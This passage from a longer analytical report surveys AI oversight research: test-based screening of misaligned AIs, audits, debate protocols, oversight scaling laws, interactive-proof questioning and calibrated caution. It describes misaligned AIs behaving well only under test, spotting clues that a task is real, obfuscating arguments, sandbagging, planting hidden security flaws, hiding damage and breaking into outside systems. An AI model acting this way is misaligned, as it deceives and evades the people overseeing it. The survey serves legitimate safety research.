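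In their model, an AI can take a good action or a bad one. An aligned AI prefers the good action, while a misaligned AI prefers the bad one and would rather not be deployed at all than have to take the good one. The principal runs a number of tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. Since a misaligned AI cannot tell the tests from the real task, it has to behave well with the same probability in each. If that probability is low, it will fail a test. If it is very high, the AI will probably pass, but will then do what the principal wants in the real task.

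Chen and colleagues derive the probability that is best for the misaligned AI. With N tests, it is NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)), where the AI gains R from taking the bad action in the real task and loses 1 from taking the good action there. The table uses R = 9 and a 10% initial chance of misalignment.

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned AI behaves well in each task | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an AI that has passed is misaligned |
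|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The tests therefore screen out most misaligned AIs. They also limit misbehavior by the few that pass, because a misaligned AI cannot treat the real task differently from the tests. One that happens to pass all 50 tests still has an 88% chance of behaving well in the real task.

A principal that values good actions enough may want to use even a misaligned AI. Suppose it promises to use any AI that behaves well in slightly less than 90% of a very large number of tests. With R = 9, a misaligned AI will meet that standard, because it gains from being used as long as it can misbehave more than 10% of the time. Unlike screening, which does not need a binding promise, this works only if the AI believes the promise. A principal that gains from using even a misaligned AI will be tempted to use one that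 fails the tests, and an AI that expects this has no reason to behave well in them.

This scheme relies on the AI forgetting earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers them but does not know how many tests there will be. The principal can do as well as before if it can commit to a random number of tests. Otherwise the scheme fails, because a misaligned AI that reaches the last possible task knows that the task is real and behaves badly. A principal worried about misalignment therefore won't let the AI get there. The task before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies.

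Screening can work even when an AI can partly tell tests from real tasks. Even if the AI judges a task 90% likely to be real, enough tests will still catch misbehavior, as long as every clue it might see in the real task also appears in some minimum share of the tests. A single clue that never appears in tests is enough to defeat the method, because the AI can behave perfectly until it sees that clue.

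Current models do not reliably meet this condition. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite, and the incident in which Claude Mythos deliberately submitted a worse solution, show that models can take account of who might be watching, but not how often they do so or whether developers could remove every clue that a task is real. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that convincing simulations are feasible for valuable work that involves long-term planning.

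They also assume that the principal can judge each test perfectly, and give proving a mathematical conjecture as an example of a task where this is possible. The method spares the principal from verifying real outcomes, but somebody still has to be able to recognize a good answer.

### Paying for an audit

In an intermediate case, the principal can pay to find out what the agent knows. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add this option to a model with an agent biased towards higher decisions. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything below the cap, or ask for an audit if it needs to go higher. If the audit shows that the cap is sufficiently harmful, the principal allows the best decision.

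To illustrate the benefit, suppose the right interest rate is between 2% and 6% in normal times, but 5% of the time an emergency requires a rate of 10%. The Bank always wants a rate 1.5 points too high, and an audit is as bad for ministers as a loss of 3. The best cap for normal times is 4.5%.

- With that cap and no audits, ministers lose 2.58 on average, mostly because of emergencies.
- With no cap, they lose 2.25.
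- With the cap and an audit in emergencies, they lose 1.22.

Without an audit, ministers could not simply add 10% as an option. When the right rate was 5.9%, the Bank would want 7.4%, and it would declare an emergency because 7.4% is closer to 10% than to 4.5%.

The working-paper version, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), adds that when audits are more expensive, the principal may prefer to audit only intermediate decisions. For this to work, the principal must be willing to impose decisions it knows are inefficient after an audit. If it cannot commit to doing so, the escape clause is always best. The paper gives company investment budgets and government fiscal rules as examples of where such clauses are used.

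As audits become more expensive, the principal uses them less, until it relies only on a simple cap, as in Holmström's model. This result is less severe than the collapse of honest service in the credence goods experiment, but Halac and Yared assume that the principal knows the agent's bias and can trust whatever the audit finds.

### Late, noisy, costly and unknowable outcomes

People may be unable to verify an outcome for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

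Some outcomes can't be checked for decades. If an AI designs a pension plan for today's 25-year-olds, nobody will know for forty years whether they have enough to live on. The principal could ask the AI to design plans for people who started work in 1980 and compare the results with what happened, but an AI that knows the history of the stock market since then will do well on this test and will probably recognise it. Starting with small, reversible decisions doesn't help much either, because even a small pension plan takes decades to evaluate.

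Noise is easier to deal with if similar decisions come up often. Suppose ministers can work out the right interest rate afterwards, but only with a typical error of 2 points. They can learn almost nothing about the Bank's bias from one decision. Averaging over 64 decisions, which takes eight years at eight decisions a year, reduces the error to a quarter of a point. That is enough to distinguish a bias of half a point from none. Detecting a bias half as large would take 32 years, and the Bank's staff might have changed by then.

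Other outcomes can be verified if someone pays for it. A law firm that has an AI sort a million documents could hire lawyers to read them all again, but then using the AI would have saved nothing. The firm can instead have lawyers read a random sample. The escape clause and the calculation with 50 checks both suit this situation, because an agent that cannot predict the sample has to treat every document as if someone might read it.

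Other outcomes could not be discovered with any amount of time, repetition or money. Suppose an AI advises a government to give up a disputed island, and no war follows. The advice may have prevented a war, or there may never have been any danger of one. A doctor whose patient recovers after surgery faces the same difficulty, but can compare thousands of patients who had the operation with thousands who did not. The government cannot make that kind of comparison because it has only a single case.

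People would sometimes disagree about a decision even if they knew all its consequences. An AI might recommend lower living standards now to benefit people born 500 years from now, and no measurement could show that it had struck the right balance. The government could later ask its citizens whether they approved, but by then the same AI might have been advising them for years and could have influenced their answers.

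When outcomes cannot be verified afterwards, the principal has to estimate the agent's aims from evidence about other tasks. A government that has watched an AI run hospitals well for a decade can reasonably trust it with more hospitals. To trust it with the island, the government also has to believe that the AI behaves the same way when nobody will ever be able to check the outcome.

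## Whether checking can keep pace with expertise

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. If decisions were like this, a government might be able to tell whether an AI's plan for the disputed island was sound, even if it could never have devised the plan itself.

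Scalable oversight methods are designed to exploit this difference so that a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. In most of them, the overseer judges the agent's arguments, or single steps in its work, because it can't judge the outcomes. In the formula for the value of a check, the goal is to keep v (the share of hostile decisions that the check catches) high as the expertise gap L widens.

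The share of good decisions that the check wrongly flags, f, matters too. If a check is equally accurate on good and hostile decisions, with accuracy a, a principal can tolerate a chance of hostility of up to a/(6 − 5a) under full delegation. A coin toss gives 14%, the same as no check at all. An accuracy of 60% raises the figure to 20%, and 90% raises it to 60%. (The conversions of experimental results into tolerable chances of hostility below are new calculations. They assume that hostile decisions would slip through as often as the errors in each experiment did.)

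### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards the system the judge picks and penalizes the other equally. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. An honest debater has to find only one false step in a dishonest argument, and the judge has to assess only that step.

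*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large software change. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation to show that it doesn't. The second then picks a single step in the trace, a call to an outside library, and says the library works differently. When the first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that the documentation describes another version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

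Each round narrows the dispute. If every round halves the disputed part of the argument, twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, so the judge's task barely grows with the size of the problem.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by making the false step impossible to find. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will almost certainly challenge a range that is empty, and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and debaters in earlier experiments came up with the tactic without prompting.

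In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, a prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a claim that a human can judge. The prover earns points for exposing errors in the estimates, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw in the claim.

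Suppose one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and gain little from it. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can match a dishonest prover, on average, with a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to the parts and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so is stable, because up to a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed without reversing it. An argument with a hundred steps that must all hold is much less stable.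 If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error.

The new rules therefore reject some sound arguments to avoid accepting unsound ones, which raises f to protect v. This is often worthwhile. For example, a principal whose check catches 90% of hostile decisions and rejects half of the good ones can still tolerate a 45% chance of hostility. The loss could grow with expertise, though, if a superhuman agent's best ideas depend on long and delicate chains of reasoning.

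The guarantee also assumes that the human judges the last small claim correctly. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computing rises with the number of parts in each round, and going from two parts to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

### Debates before human and AI judges

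Experiments up to 2024 mostly found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, the benefit was small or inconsistent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 human judges who were not experts in the subjects under debate. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half of the time, and answered the judge's questions.

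| Arrangement | Correct beforehand | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. Debate helped people correct themselves, but a single judge's accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With a check that is 57.6% accurate, a principal could tolerate an 18% chance of hostility, compared with 14% without a check. The weighted vote would raise the tolerable chance to 24%.

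With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Discussion among judges could also do harm. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

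The debaters in this experiment did not know what the judges believed, and nobody had trained them to win. Carro and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Another 2026 study found that training with debate reduced cheating compared with a standard method. So it is unclear whether debaters trained to win would raise or lower the human judges' 57.6%.

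Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

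| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, so v rose by 0.07 to 0.10. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

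A wider expertise gap should make it easier to find a critic that outperforms the judge, but it may also leave the judge unable to test what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues cannot separate these effects with five pairings, and they warn that their explanation may not apply to work that no program can score.

### Oversight as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between it and the AI it oversees. They had language models play four games, each of which pits an overseer against an AI trying to evade it. They gave every model a separate Elo rating for its skill in each role and compared these with its general rating. Elo ratings are the scores used in chess, and a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time.

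| Game | What the overseer must do | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the other three games' but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. At that accuracy, a principal could tolerate a 15% chance that the agent is hostile, barely more than with no check. All four success rates fall further as the gap widens, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

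The estimates already allow for the best use of intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. As an invented example, suppose that an AI is 800 points above its overseer, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an AI of equal ability. Direct oversight would succeed 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76% of the time, and all four would succeed 33% of the time. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, direct oversight would succeed only 1% of the time, and adding steps would lower the chance of success further.

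Engels and colleagues found one encouraging pattern in debate, where the judges' skill improved with general ability but the debaters' skill did not, so better judges may be able to cope with very persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the reviewers, mainly because the attackers wrote more working backdoors, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. The researchers prompted the models to play hostile roles, and a model that is good at role-playing an escape may be bad at escaping. The results are therefore more useful for understanding the general problem than for estimating the chance of controlling any real system.

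Whether checking keeps pace will also depend on how much effort people put into oversight. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race in which AI capability and oversight each grow with the labour devoted to them. In one example, so much labour moves to oversight that AI capability no longer explodes. Oversight still grows only roughly as the square root of capability, because the example assumes that research on oversight gets harder more quickly than research on capability. Nobody knows whether it does, and the paper recommends measuring it.

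### Questioning a single adviser

Most people who consult an AI have no second AI to argue against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how such a person could still reach a reliable verdict. They draw on interactive proofs, a field of computer science in which a weak verifier questions an all-powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The person doesn't count the AI's explanations as evidence, however convincing, and relies only on checks whose chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever the AI says.

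Suppose an AI claims its conference schedule contains no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee must not speak in two sessions at once. For each check, she draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one. If she carries out a check correctly with probability c, a false claim passes that check with probability at most 1 − c/J. She rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once a false claim would have had less than a preset chance, such as 5%, of passing every check so far.

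With 100 requirements and c at 0.9, she would need 332 checks. If each check could expose a false claim half of the time, six would be enough. But each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, so with six checks she is guaranteed only a 53% chance of accepting a true claim, even if the AI always answers properly. An organiser who was right 99% of the time would need five such checks and would accept a true claim at least 95% of the time.

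This guarantee holds even against an adviser of unlimited ability, so for tasks that allow such checks, v can stay high however wide the expertise gap becomes. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks without a definite right answer, including contested judgements, and they have not tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

They also report simulations in which one language model questioned another in ordinary conversation, without the formal checks. The test problems came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). A rejection here means the verifier did not accept the adviser's original answer unchanged.

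| Adviser and verifier | Test | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Tolerable chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 96% | 46% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 85% | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 63% | 27% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 68% | 75% | 11% |

With the same two Claude models, checking helped on easier questions but was worse than no checking on harder ones. We would expect this if v collapsed, but the adviser's first answers on HLE were right only 19% of the time, so the questions were too hard for both models.

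When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, it fooled the verifier 6% of the time. When they told it that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9%, but the difference could be due to chance. These two scripted strategies do not test the verifier against an adviser that has learned its weaknesses.

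### Adjusting caution to results

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method in which the overseers do not have to know which decision is right. They only score each option and a safe default, such as doing nothing. For each option, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the default, multiplies the total by a caution level, and subtracts the result from the agent's own score. The system then chooses the option with the highest remaining score.

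The caution level rises after a harmful decision and falls after a harmless one. If the principal wants harm in at most 5% of decisions, one harmful decision raises the level as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. This keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 5% for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

The guarantee holds only if the default never does harm, the overseers' scores distinguish every other option from it, and somebody observes whether each decision did harm. These observations can be somewhat noisy or late. If they arrive up to 100 decisions late, the guaranteed limit after 1,000 decisions is about ten percentage points higher, and the difference then fades.

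Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the solutions, each seeing only four other files from the project. The default was the least thorough solution, which never contained a deliberate flaw.

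| Target rate of harm | Solutions used that contained a deliberate flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the trade-off was poor. At the 5% target, it solved seven more problems than always using the default, but it let through 15 security flaws. A company would be better off with the default unless it considered a flaw less than half as bad as an unsolved problem.

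Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also cannot replace checking decisions after the fact, because it depends on those checks. When harm goes unnoticed, the method counts the decision as harmless and lowers the caution level, so an agent that hid its damage would steadily gain freedom.

### Advisers with opposing aims

A principal might also get good advice from several misaligned agents if their biases pull in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals are to help the patient and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drugs. Each extra sale for one company is a sale lost by another, so the biases cancel out when averaged across the systems.

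Their condition is that the user's aims lie in or near the convex hull of the advisers' aims, meaning that some weighted average of what the advisers want comes close to what the user wants. Suppose one adviser wants interest rates half a point too high and another wants them half a point too low. The average of their losses equals the ministers' loss plus 0.25, whatever the decision and the right rate, so the condition holds exactly. If the first adviser wanted rates half a point too high and the second a full point too high, no weighting would work.

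When a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs matches the ministers' aims, competition forces the advisers to be useful. If the ministers were doing worse than they would with a perfectly aligned adviser, either adviser could start advising as an aligned one would, and the ministers would follow that advice. The ministers would gain, which would raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs. At least one adviser would therefore benefit from switching, so the original situation could not have been stable. If the weighted average misses the ministers' aims by up to ε, the ministers end up within 2ε of the result they would get with a perfectly aligned adviser.

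Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist by having an AI rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and then having 100 slightly different versions of it do the same. The best weighted average of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the error was about 70% lower. The theorem assumes such weights exist, but the user doesn't have to know them.

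The users in the theorem must know how each adviser behaves. In one version, the user tests all the advisers and then relies on the one that gives the best results, which requires some way to judge results. The proof also considers only one adviser changing its strategy at a time, so it does not cover collusion. AI systems also may not differ in the ways that matter. If developers all train their models in similar ways, the models could share a bias, such as a tendency to seek a grader's approval, and adding more models would not bring the average of their aims any closer to the user's.

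### Proofs and open-ended work

Mathematics comes closest to perfect checking. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can confirm every step, even if very few people could have found the proof.

Even without a formal proof, checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a random test that checks a proposed product in about n² operations and catches a wrong one at least half of the time. Doubling n makes the multiplication take about eight times as long but the test only about four times as long, so the advantage of checking grows with the size of the task.

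For a formal proof, v is practically 1 and f practically 0, so the principal could use a prover that was almost certainly hostile. The principal can leave the choice of method entirely to the AI, because a strange proof that passes is as good as an elegant one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The check also doesn't cover what the AI did while searching for the proof. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were also looking for correct answers, so letting an AI choose its argument should not mean letting it act on other people's computers.

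Elasky and colleagues note that AI models lag behind in open-ended fields such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where programs have more trouble scoring the results. Developers who train models for such work rely largely on ratings from human experts, which are expensive, or from other AI models, which can be unreliable. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. A hostile agent could exploit biases like these.

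Experts can grade work in their field because they know how to do it themselves, but this will help less once an AI understands the field much better than they do. Splitting an argument into small steps may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

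### Checking policy decisions

Policy decisions are more like this kind of work than like proofs, although parts of them are easy to check. In the AI's plan for the disputed island, officials could verify the cost estimates, the wording of treaties and the number of ships in the neighbour's navy, but not the claim that the neighbour would otherwise invade. No check could settle whether peace is worth the loss of the island.

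A hostile agent that knows where officials are least likely to find harm would put it there. Suppose officials can catch 99% of harmful changes in nine-tenths of a plan but only 10% in the rest. Their average detection rate is 90%, which would let them tolerate a 63% chance that the agent is hostile. But if the agent targets the weak tenth, the detection rate v is only 10%, and the tolerable chance falls to 16%.

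Debate would help officials find the claim the plan depends on, but they would still have to judge that claim. Monetary policy is fairly well suited to debate, because a case for higher rates can draw on many separate figures, and one bad figure need not overturn it. The case for giving up the island might depend on a single reading of one leader's intentions. Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest prover could lose that argument even if its reading were right.

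### How to tell whether checking is keeping pace

The studies above do not establish how v changes with the gap on decisions like these. A direct test could use finished trials whose results only the evaluators know, as proposed earlier for measuring bias, but the trials would be of policies such as job-training schemes. One AI would recommend the best scheme it could find, while another would be trained to get the judges to accept the worst. The same pool of judges would assess recommendations from several generations of AI, with and without debate.

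The evaluators would need to record separately the share of hostile recommendations the judges reject (v) and the share of good ones they reject (f). Checking would be keeping pace if v held steady and f did not rise. It would have collapsed if the judges rejected both kinds equally often. In between, v could stay high only because the judges had begun to reject anything they did not understand. Each generation would need a fairly large sample, since it takes about 340 judgements to reliably distinguish 57.6% accuracy from guessing.

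Even a good result in such a test would show what people can check, and they may check less in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and notes that organisations may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence.
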